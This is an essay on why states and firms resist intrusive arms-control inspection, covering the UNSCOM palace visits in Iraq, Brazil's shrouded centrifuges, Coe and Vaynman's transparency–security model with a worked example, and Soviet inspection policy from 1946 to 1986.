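# Resistance to intrusive verification on grounds of sovereignty and commercial secrecy, from Soviet arms control to AI

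## What inspection reveals and why states and firms resist it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. Treaties on weapons, chemicals and greenhouse gases all depend on it to some degree, as would any agreement between states to limit artificial intelligence. The most direct way to verify is to send inspectors, but the states and firms that would have to admit them have often refused. The Soviet Union turned down foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War. Chemical manufacturers in the 1980s feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets, and China objected to international review of its emissions at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. Governments and AI companies now raise similar objections to inspection of data centers, training code and model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. In each case, inspectors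 sent to check one fact are likely to learn others as well.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check. Iraq kept the inspectors out of eight "presidential sites", which included Saddam Hussein's palaces, until February 1998, when it signed a memorandum with the UN Secretary-General. Between 26 March and 2 April, about 71 inspectors briefly visited roughly 1,000 buildings, with 20 senior diplomats as observers, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (1998). They found no prohibited material, but most of the buildings were empty. Charles Duelfer, who led the experts, stressed that the mission was a survey and not a search, and that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare.

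The inspectors nevertheless learned a good deal that had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction:

- the location and general purpose of most buildings on the eight sites, with sketches of them
- the exact boundaries of the sites, which they fixed with satellite positioning equipment
- the view from the air, which they photographed from a helicopter
- the layout of the heating and cooling system at one site, and of its underground drains
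- the presence of air defence batteries near the edge of another, which Iraq offered to move

Iraqi officials objected on grounds of national security to the inspectors' aerial photography, positioning equipment and sketches of the palaces, and they asked who else would see the results. Anyone planning to bomb the palaces or kill Saddam Hussein would have wanted much of the same information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off, because monitoring open enough to catch cheating may also reveal facts that weaken the inspected state.

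### Kinds of verification

Verification methods differ in how much the inspected party has to give up. The least demanding is self-reporting, in which a state declares what it has. A declaration is worth little unless someone can test it, so negotiators usually pair it with a stronger method. For example, according to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to make full declarations about its weapons programs, which inspectors then had to verify. Even self-reporting can reveal more than the state declares, because a reader can sometimes infer what was left out.

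Other methods need no permission. National technical means are a state's own tools for watching another from outside, such as satellites and seismometers. Spies and newspaper readers did similar work before satellites existed. A state can also help outsiders watch without letting them roam, by agreeing to overflights or to portal monitoring, the continuous watching of everything that leaves a plant's gates.

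In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place on the inspected party's territory. Many inspections are routine visits to sites the host has declared. A challenge inspection is harder to accept because it takes place at short notice at a site that another party suspects, whether or not the host ever declared it. Managed access can make it more acceptable by letting the host shroud or withhold sensitive items while still giving inspectors enough to judge compliance. The most intrusive form allows inspection at any place and any time, with no right of refusal. Iraq's 1998 memorandum promised something close to this, "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", but it also bound UNSCOM to respect Iraq's concerns about security, sovereignty and dignity. In practice, the two sides negotiated access during the inspections. Iraq opened parts of the main Baghdad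 palace to only four senior officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Ends Visits to Presidential Sites in Iraq*.

### Four motives for refusing

One reason states turn inspectors away is the principle that no outsider has authority on national territory. In its pure form, this objection is about who gives the orders, not what inspectors see. At Basrah, Iraq cited national dignity when it refused to let an UNSCOM helicopter land inside the palace grounds. The helicopter landed just outside and the head of the mission went in by car, so the refusal only inconvenienced the inspectors.

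Fear of espionage concerns information that would help an enemy, whether it reveals a strength, such as a missile's performance, or a weakness. Britain opposed inspection of its forces between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Coe and Vaynman found in cabinet papers that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and that ministers feared that if France saw how little Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

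A firm, or a state that owns one, may instead fear for its commercial secrets. A leak would benefit a competitor, quite possibly one in a friendly country. Negotiators use the term "confidential business information" for facts that lose value if rivals learn them, such as recipes, process conditions and customers.

The remaining motive is to hide a violation. No violator will admit to this, so it has to cite one of the other motives, and honest objectors come under suspicion too.

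An outsider can best tell these motives apart by seeing how the objector responds to a less revealing procedure that would still catch cheating. A state guarding unrelated secrets has good reason to accept the procedure, while one hiding a violation would want to refuse it. A state objecting on principle may refuse to admit any foreign inspector, however little he would see, yet provide the same information itself.

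Brazil faced roughly this test in 2004, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, wanted to inspect a new uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil had hidden the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, behind panels. It said they were novel technology that needed protection from industrial competitors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The foreign ministry offered "complete control" of the material the plant produced, including its level of enrichment, the Brazilian public broadcaster EBC reported in *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). In October 2004 inspectors saw the pipes and valves, but the panels still hid other components.

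The two sides apparently settled late that year. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil could keep shrouding the centrifuges' magnetic bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The IAEA's plan added surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the rows of centrifuges. Brazil thus accepted a procedure that focused on the uranium and left the machines mostly out of sight, as a state with a real trade secret would.

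This inference depends on the substitute procedure, however, which critics thought was weak. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that with a screen in place, inspectors could hardly be sure that nobody had connected the centrifuges to a hidden supply of uranium. It added that the IAEA had a long history of keeping commercial secrets. There were also persistent rumors that Brazil was hiding the foreign origin of its centrifuge design, possibly German or Pakistani. A state with that kind of secret would have no reason to stop inspectors from measuring its uranium. Brazil's acceptance was therefore fair evidence that it was not diverting material to a bomb, and Squassoni and Fite saw no reason to doubt its basic commitment not to do so. But its acceptance could not show that the bearings were all Brazil had to protect.

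### Coe and Vaynman's model

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman asked why states so seldom agree to limit arms when arming is expensive for everyone. Fear of cheating seemed to them an insufficient explanation, since a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. They built a bargaining model to show when a state will allow inspection.

In this game, state A watches state B, which might arm. They divide disputed goods worth 1 in each period, and the game can continue indefinitely. Each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action that ends the game, such as war or an arms race. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in arms. Under a deal, A offers B more than it otherwise would, and B does not arm. The deal collapses if A detects cheating.

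When B stays closed, A has only her own intelligence to rely on. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(Wn − Vp)

where

- δ is the discount factor, the weight both sides give to the next period relative to this one, so that the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ)
- λ is the probability that an investment in arms succeeds within one period
- τc is the probability that A detects an investment while B is closed
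- S is the surplus from the deal: the total value of 1/(1 − δ) minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed
- k is the cost to B of investing
- Wn is what B can expect from a conflict once he is newly armed
- Vp is what B can expect if A catches and punishes him

The right side is B's incentive to arm, which is the discounted chance of becoming newly armed times his gain from it, minus the cost of trying. The left side is what he stands to lose. S is the largest reward A can offer for good behavior, and B loses it if the new arms appear (probability λ) or if the attempt fails and A notices it (probability τc(1 − λ)).

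If A's own intelligence is too poor for this, B can open up to inspection, which raises the probability of detection from τc to τo. An open deal must meet two conditions, one of which is the inequality above with τo in place of τc. S and Vp may also change, because A can now punish B by attacking while her inspectors' knowledge is fresh. If A prefers attacking to having no deal, the attack becomes the punishment, and S and Vp must be calculated from it.

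The other condition is the security requirement:

1 + δWA − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

WA is A's value from a conflict that she starts while B is open, and Vc is B's value when there is no deal. Either side can break the agreement openly. A can exploit what her inspectors have learned, and B can expel them and start arming. A deal has to give each side at least as much as it would get by breaking it, so WA and Vc cannot add up to more than there is to share. WA rises as the inspectors' knowledge becomes more useful, and past some level of openness A can no longer be trusted to leave B alone.

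The two conditions set a minimum and a maximum level of openness, and if the minimum exceeds the maximum, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman also prove that a deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing of military use, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if detection is not certain.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let δ = 0.9, so that the whole future is worth 10, and let λ = 0.2 and k = 0.5. Suppose that a conflict with B closed would be worth 5 to A and 4 to B, and that B would get 9 once newly armed. Then Wn − Vp = 5, S = 10 − 5 − 4 = 1, and the temptation to cheat is −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.4.

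| Case | Detection | Conflict value to A, to B | S | Left side | Temptation | Security sum (limit 10) | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B closed | 0.1 | 5, 4 | 1 | 0.252 | 0.40 | does not apply | No |
| B open, nothing useful leaks | 0.5 | 5, 4 | 1 | 0.540 | 0.40 | 9.50 | Yes |
| B open, some leakage | 0.5 | 5.3, 4 | 0.7 | 0.378 | 0.40 | 9.77 | No |
| B wide open, heavy leakage | 0.8 | 5.7, 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.605 | 0.49 | 10.13 | No |

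In the third case, the inspectors' knowledge raises A's prospects in a conflict from 5 to 5.3. A now needs more from the deal to stay in it, which leaves less to reward B, so B does slightly better by cheating. The security requirement is still met, so raising the probability of detection to 0.55 would be enough to save the deal, provided the extra access exposed nothing further. In the fourth case, secret cheating is no longer worthwhile, because detection is good and punishment would hurt. But the security requirement fails, because A would gain too much by attacking and B would gain too much by expelling the inspectors.

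Trade secrets fit this model awkwardly. In the model, leaks matter because they help A in a fight. A chemical firm's stolen recipe enriches a competitor but makes nobody easier to attack, so the loss is closer to a plain cost of letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman leave such costs out because they consider inspection budgets tiny compared with the costs of arming, though they allow that a high enough cost could prevent a deal even without any trade-off.

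The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what is being limited. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and slow, so a ban on producing bomb material needs inspectors in only a few places. Turning that material into weapons takes little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so enforcing a ban on it might mean opening many military bases to inspectors. The severity also depends on what else is kept at the same site. A civilian firm's plant in a country with a free press holds fewer state secrets than an army factory in a dictatorship.

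### Iraq: obstruction without weapons

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a trade-off too severe for any deal. It obstructed inspectors, but investigators established after the 2003 invasion that it had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

The suspicion had a basis, since Iraq had concealed parts of its nuclear program and most of its biological program for years after the Gulf War, and inspectors discovered them only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. The United States therefore could not rely on watching from outside, and inspectors had to see the places where Iraq might hide things. These included the palaces, which were large enough for serious weapons work and were also where Saddam lived, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and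 protecting Saddam.

The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam's domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved palaces, the Special Security Office or similarly sensitive sites.

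Most American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof of guilt. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how US analysts came to assume that the regime was being deceptive because it had weapons to hide. The CIA's own 2006 review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted the agency's analysts for not seeing events from the standpoint of "a paranoid dictatorship".

Outsiders would have struggled to tell whether Iraq was refusing inspections to hide weapons or to protect Saddam Hussein. The locations it closed to inspectors did not help, because secrets about weapons and secrets about Saddam's safety would have been in the same rooms. Offering Iraq a less revealing procedure and seeing whether it accepted would have misled them. In 1998 Iraq accepted visits to the palaces with a month's notice and diplomats present, and the United Nations team found bare buildings. But it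 refused a continuing right of access, without which the visits could not have caught much. That refusal made Iraq look like a violator, when by then it was mostly a regime afraid of being overthrown.

Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. This is harder to accept, because it requires that the United States wanted to disarm Iraq more than to remove Saddam, and by their own account Washington was working to remove him while the inspections were going on.

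A neutral inspector is supposed to solve this problem by reporting only whether a state complies. Egel and Vaynman (2021) write in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that every party must believe such a third party can both detect violations and keep each state's secrets. UNSCOM officially had this role, but Iraq had good reason to doubt that it could keep Iraq's secrets.

### Arms that outsiders can count

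States have mostly limited the things they can watch without inspection, as one would expect if they find inspection so hard to accept. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships, which took years to build, usually in open view. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and judging the size of their guns. The powers reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers and conscripts could fill out an army quickly, so any limit would have needed inspectors. The Allies had shown that such inspection was feasible by imposing it on Germany after 1918, but Britain would not accept it for itself.

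Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. The superpowers signed few agreements, and most of those covered arms that each could monitor on its own. Their best comparison is between two similar proposals. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at current levels, with extensive inspection. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their production facilities either. By the SALT I agreement of 1972, both sides had satellites that could count missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves. The negotiators dropped inspection and limited launchers instead of missiles. The comparison is imperfect because a freeze in 1964 would also have kept the Soviet Union in second place. But the switch from missiles to launchers is hard to explain except by what each side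 could see.

Earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher and Allan Krass, recognized fear of espionage as an obstacle but considered domestic politics the main one. They argued that agreements failed because hawks demanded more verification than any negotiator could obtain, or used verification as a respectable reason to oppose treaties they already disliked. Coe and Vaynman reply that the dispute between hawks and doves mattered only because intrusive monitoring was dangerous. If it had been harmless, both governments could have settled the dispute by adopting whatever level of inspection the most suspicious hawk demanded.

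The reply works against hawks who sincerely want better verification. It is less effective against those who want no treaty, because they can always ask for more. It also does not fully account for domestic politics on the inspected side. Soviet military leaders resisted inspectors before the Soviet Union accepted them under the INF Treaty, the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. Evidence in Coe and Vaynman's appendix suggests that part of what the generals wanted to hide was disorganization and waste. The Politburo's civilians decided that exposure would embarrass the army without weakening the country, and they overruled the generals. The model treats the danger of being inspected as given, but in Moscow the generals and the civilians estimated it differently.

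## 1946 to 1986: the Soviet refusal of foreign inspectors and its exceptions

In 1946, a year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, the Soviet Union first had to decide whether to admit foreign arms inspectors. Over the next forty years it usually refused, but it offered inspections several times and signed two agreements that provided for them. These exceptions help explain the refusals because they show which secrets Soviet leaders were willing to risk.

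### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his negotiator, presented an American plan to control atomic energy to a new United Nations commission of 12 states. The plan built on a State Department report that drew on the advice of a board of mostly scientists. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the board argued against relying on inspection. It wanted an international authority to own and run the dangerous plants, leaving only the safe ones to governments.

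Baruch's inspectors would therefore have belonged to a much larger organization. The authority would have owned or managed every plant that could make material for a bomb, taken control of the world's uranium and thorium, and licensed and inspected all other atomic work. Its staff would have had the right to enter every member country. In the Soviet Union, foreigners would have run factories, surveyed for ore and looked for hidden plants. Baruch also wanted punishment for violators to be guaranteed, with no veto to protect them. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working.

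Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he argued that the American plan came from a wish to give one country a monopoly. He said the United States could go on making bombs until everyone else had accepted its whole system of control, which gave it a means of political pressure in the meantime. He also objected that the authority would own and run atomic plants. Above all, he defended the veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose sanctions only if its five permanent members agreed, and he said an exception for atomic violations would treat the great powers as the countries most likely to cheat.

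Gromyko accepted that a control body could carry out inspections under its own rules and decide some matters by majority vote. Warren Austin, the American delegate, concluded hopefully that only a question of law still divided the two sides. But that question mattered, because under the Soviet version the Soviet Union could have vetoed any punishment even after inspectors reported a Soviet violation. The dispute over sovereignty was more about who would own the plants and who could impose penalties than about whether to admit foreign inspectors.

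Cables from Stalin's archive show how the Soviet Union came to offer inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned in October 1946 that his government's position was weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control, with "special inspection bodies", within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later, commenting only that inspection of general arms reductions should be separate, because it would be temporary and atomic inspection would be permanent.

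Stalin had started a crash program to build his own bomb in August 1945 and did not slow it while these cables went back and forth. In the Wilson Center's interpretation, he wanted to criticize the American plan while offering a coherent alternative, whether or not he thought an agreement possible. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and did not expect Truman to give up his. Offering to accept inspectors was also fairly safe as long as Moscow kept its veto.

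The Baruch Plan is poor evidence that the Soviet Union feared inspectors, because the plan would have stopped Stalin from building a bomb while the United States still had several. A more discreet form of inspection would not have saved it. The UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto kept them from passing the Security Council. The negotiators admitted a stalemate in 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet nuclear test.

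### Open Skies and what secrecy protected

President Eisenhower proposed a much lighter form of inspection at the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955. Under his plan, later known as Open Skies, the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Neither side would have to disarm or let inspectors into its factories. Eisenhower wanted to make it harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told him that the plan was espionage. In May the Soviet Union had proposed its own safeguard against surprise attack, with international observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields.

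Khrushchev had a point, because the Americans would have learned far more from aerial photographs than the Soviets would. *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer 1985), a study by a US Air Force colonel, lists what a Soviet analyst could read about American forces without any inspection, including congressional hearings, the press, journals such as *Aviation Week* and the Defense Department's annual reports. The Americans had few comparable sources on Soviet forces, and they wanted the photographs enough to take them without permission. The CIA was already developing the U-2 spy plane when Eisenhower made his offer, and it began flying the U-2 over the Soviet Union in July 1956.

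The photographs would have helped American planners find the bases, factories and railways to bomb in a war. They would also have shown how little some of the bases held. Khrushchev boasted about his intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade American intelligence that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, which might have encouraged an attack. The transparency–security trade-off was severe because the facts that would have calmed American fears would also have revealed the American advantage.

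By hiding how few missiles it had, the Soviet Union probably also encouraged the United States to build more. As Shearer points out, a state that knows little about its rival tends to arm against what the rival might have.

### Bargaining over test-ban inspections

A treaty banning nuclear tests needed inspectors for a narrower purpose. Seismometers could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, so a team would sometimes have to visit the area and look for signs of a test, such as drilling or radioactivity. Experts from both sides of the Cold War studied the problem at Geneva in 1958. As the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* explains, they agreed that a sufficient network of control posts and ordinary seismic stations could identify and locate at least 90 percent of disturbances equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion. The rest might still lead to as many as 100 demands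 for inspection a year.

Diplomats therefore bargained over a quota, the number of unexplained tremors that one side could investigate each year on the other's territory.

| Date | Western request per year | Soviet offer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 1962 | 12 to 20 | 2 or 3 for a time, later none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3, with a hint that it might be withdrawn |
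| August 1963 | No inspections: the treaty leaves out underground tests | No inspections |

Khrushchev renewed his offer of two or three inspections in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He thought the two sides had almost agreed, because he understood that the American ambassador Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States might accept between two and four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was between eight and ten. Kennedy considered that range a large concession and had hoped Khrushchev would match it, but Khrushchev thought he had already met the American figure.

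Kennedy also tried to address the fear of espionage by offering to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and could move freely within a limited area. A host could, for instance, have flown them there in its own aircraft with the windows covered. Kennedy promised to keep the inspections separate from the search for other information about the Soviet Union. He admitted he did not fully understand why the inspections caused Khrushchev such difficulty.

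The two leaders also disagreed about where inspectors could go. Khrushchev wanted to confine them to earthquake regions. Kennedy answered that an unexplained tremor in a region without earthquakes would be especially suspicious. He recognized that such a tremor might by chance occur at a secret defense installation, but he could suggest only that the two sides would find some arrangement. They made more progress on unmanned seismic stations, and Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of them to suit Kennedy.

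The Americans calculated the inspection quota from the number of unidentified tremors, but the Soviet side saw it as a political concession, so a request for more inspections looked like an attempt to extract a larger one. Khrushchev wrote on 7 January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered two or three a year solely to reach agreement. Nine days later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, his negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko complained that the Americans had failed to appreciate this "decision of principle". He added that by cutting their request in half they had shown that the original number had no basis.

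The difference between three inspections and seven did affect the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union remained unexplained, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose *q* of the 50 at random. The chance of visiting at least one test would be

1 − C(45, *q*) / C(50, *q*)

where C(*n*, *q*) is the number of ways to choose *q* tremors from *n*. This comes to 28 percent with three inspections, 55 percent with seven and 93 percent with twenty. For a single secret test, the figures would be only 6, 14 and 40 percent. Inspectors would have done better than this in practice by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even a modest risk might also have deterred a government that had a lot to lose from exposure. But the American case for more than three inspections was not just stubbornness.

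In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again with a joint letter (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They wrote that it should not be impossible to close the gap between three and seven inspections a year. But Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first, while they wanted to agree first on how inspections would work. They suggested a quota covering several years so that each side could use its inspections more flexibly. A Reuter report in The Press, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), put the Western figure at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, though the State Department denied that its ambassador had discussed numbers with Khrushchev. By then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw his own offer.

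The governments avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space (National Security Archive, 2013). Each side could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory. Moscow afterwards again held that no inspections were necessary, while the American position had not changed by 1973, according to the Congressional Record.

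Fear of spying does not fully explain this failure. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, so he evidently did not think every visit intolerable. Four more, under escort and by routes that Soviet officials chose, would probably have added little danger. But he had already made what he considered a concession, and the Americans had told him it was not enough.

### Satellites in place of inspectors

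The SALT I agreements of 1972 did without inspectors by limiting launchers, which satellites could count. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, so it could not lawfully shoot down, blind or jam a satellite that was checking compliance. Each also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment, such as covering its missile silos so that they could not be counted. This ban did not require either country to change its existing practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a navy that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

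This was a large change from the Soviet position in 1955. The Soviet Union had accepted that Americans would photograph its territory from above, and it had agreed to leave some things uncovered for them. But it had kept inspectors out, so no American could ask to see inside a building or count the missiles in a warehouse.

Satellites cannot see how many warheads a missile carries, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 barred each side from deploying a type of missile with more warheads than that type had carried in flight tests by 1 May 1979. The limit for the Soviet SS-18 was ten, though Shearer notes that it could have carried many more. Because this rule depended on watching flight tests, the treaty also banned each side from encrypting the radio signals that missiles send during tests if this would impede verification.

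Without inspectors, the two sides limited launchers rather than warheads, which encouraged each to put more warheads on every missile. The United States put three on its Minuteman III and nine or ten on its submarine-launched Poseidon without violating SALT I. Shearer argues that these missiles made a first strike more tempting, because one incoming warhead could destroy several warheads at once. He believes that a verifiable limit on warheads would have reduced the incentive to build such missiles. Soviet secrecy was only part of the cause. The United States had begun deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, two years before SALT I, and Shearer acknowledges that its eagerness to use new technology hampered arms control.

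The ban on concealment was also hard to enforce. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a 1986 memo in which the CIA found Soviet concealment more extensive than before SALT I. The two governments could bring complaints to a joint commission, but Dewey thought it had achieved very little. He was arguing for tougher verification, so he had reason to stress the failures. Even so, deliberate concealment was hard to prove from photographs when a government could not send anyone to look.

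### What the Soviet Union accepted before 1987

Khrushchev offered to admit foreign inspectors in 1962, and his successors signed a treaty in 1976 that gave Americans a right to visit the sites of some Soviet nuclear explosions. Dewey also claimed that until very recently Moscow had consistently rejected any measure that would let outside inspectors into Soviet territory. This is a common account of the decades before Mikhail Gorbachev accepted missile inspections in 1987, but the 1962 offer and the 1976 treaty show that it is wrong.

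The treaty grew out of a 1974 agreement to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both governments also needed that agreement for political reasons, to strengthen their temporary détente. But a nuclear explosion that digs a canal uses essentially the same technology as a weapon, so without a matching limit on peaceful explosions, either side could have tested large weapons under the pretext of engineering. According to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American government summary, the Ford administration did not seek ratification of the 1974 agreement until negotiators had finished the treaty on peaceful explosions.

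The 1976 treaty capped each peaceful explosion at 150 kilotons but allowed a group to total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could identify and measure each explosion. The original rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, required the host to admit the other side's personnel if a group's planned total exceeded 150 kilotons. For explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons, the host had to admit them only if both sides agreed that a visit was appropriate.

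The visitors could examine rock samples, watch the host lower the explosives into the ground and measure the shock wave with instruments in the same hole. For the largest groups they could set up their own seismic stations. They could arrive 20 days before the host began placing the explosives and travel along agreed routes within ten kilometers of the site. The protocol also protected the host's secrets in unusual detail:

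- The visitors could not look inside an explosive's canister or seek information about its design or firing equipment.
- When the visitors wanted a photograph, the host's staff took it with a fast-developing camera that the visitors' government had supplied. Both sides kept a copy.
- The visitors sent two identical sets of measuring equipment in sealed containers. The host chose one for them to use and could keep the other for up to 30 days.
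- Each set contained two data recorders. After the explosion, a random draw decided which one the visitors took home.

The duplicate equipment made it risky to smuggle in a spying device. If the Americans hid a device in both sets, the Soviet Union could find it in the set it kept. If they hid one in only one set, they had an even chance of handing over that set. The Soviet Union could not easily gain from tampering with a recorder, because the Americans might take home the other one. Negotiators later called this kind of arrangement managed access.

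The Soviet concession was real but narrow. The host chose the site and gave months of notice, so nobody could use the treaty to investigate a suspicious place. Moscow also had something to gain, since it was using nuclear explosions for civil engineering and wanted to keep the option of large excavations. The American program was ending, so most visits would have been to Soviet sites. The 1976 rules never took effect. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after a longer protocol had replaced the original.

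Between 1977 and 1980 the Soviet Union also negotiated with the United States and Britain on a complete test ban. According to a United Nations record from 1980, the three had agreed on verification by national technical means "with the possibility of on-site inspection". A government could request an inspection and present its evidence, but the government asked could refuse if it gave reasons. This was weaker than Khrushchev's quota, which would have let the West insist on a few visits. In November 1978 the Soviet Union said it would accept ten seismic stations on its territory if the Western side took on equal obligations, though it maintained that a three-year treaty did not need them.

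The three governments never finished the treaty. In July 1980 they reported that they were still negotiating verification measures, among other matters, according to the UN Committee on Disarmament. *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, an article on detecting tests with seismometers, attributes the collapse mainly to the American and British position on verification. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, attributes it to changes of government in both countries. Neither cites a Soviet refusal to admit inspectors as a cause.

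The Soviet Union went much further at Stockholm in 1986, where 35 states from Europe and North America were negotiating rules to make military exercises less alarming. Soviet diplomats had spent the first year and a half arguing for general declarations. In late summer 1986 they indicated they would accept on-site inspection, and the conference reached agreement in September. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, any participating state that doubted another's compliance could demand to inspect the area in question. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the team into the country within 36. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but this could not delay the inspection.

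These challenge inspections applied to Soviet territory as far east as the Urals. Up to four inspectors could spend 48 hours in the inspected area, on the ground or in the air, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. Inspectors had to stay out of sensitive points and defense installations, and they could not board ships or enter military vehicles and aircraft. But the host had to keep restricted areas as small as possible and could not use them to hide an exercise.

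Dewey dismissed the Soviet shift because, he said, Moscow still insisted on total control of access to its allies' territories. The text of the Stockholm agreement does not support this. The host state could escort inspectors, and both sides had to agree on the aircraft, but the host had no right to refuse an inspection. Dewey's doubt that the agreement had much bearing on missiles was better founded. Checking how many troops are on an exercise exposes far less than opening a missile factory, and the Stockholm commitments were politically rather than legally binding.

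### Explaining the refusal

Ideology is the weakest explanation for these decisions. The Soviet state was secretive, and in August 1985 a CIA official who forwarded Shearer's study to the agency's director called the Soviet Union "neurotic about secrecy and deception". He asked why the United States would want any treaty that needed on-site inspection. A year later, the Soviet Union agreed at Stockholm to inspections. General hostility to outsiders may have made every negotiation harder, but it cannot explain why the same state accepted inspectors at nuclear explosions in 1976 and refused them at missile bases.

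Fear of espionage fits the pattern better. Soviet governments agreed most readily to visits at places they had chosen or could partly close off, and they resisted aerial photography of the whole country and visits to strategic weapons. The 1976 protocol is the strongest evidence that this fear was genuine, because Moscow agreed to allow foreigners near the sites where it buried its explosives once the rules protected the explosives' design. But Moscow also gave up little by accepting these rules, and fear of espionage alone does not explain why it would accept three test-ban inspections but not seven.

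Military weakness was probably most important as a reason for refusing inspectors in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States and exposure might have invited an attack. By the time of SALT I the two sides were roughly equal, but Soviet leaders were not much more willing to open their missile sites, which suggests that weakness had not been the main reason. They still had technical secrets to protect, and they had less to gain from inspection than the Americans because they could learn so much about American forces from public sources.

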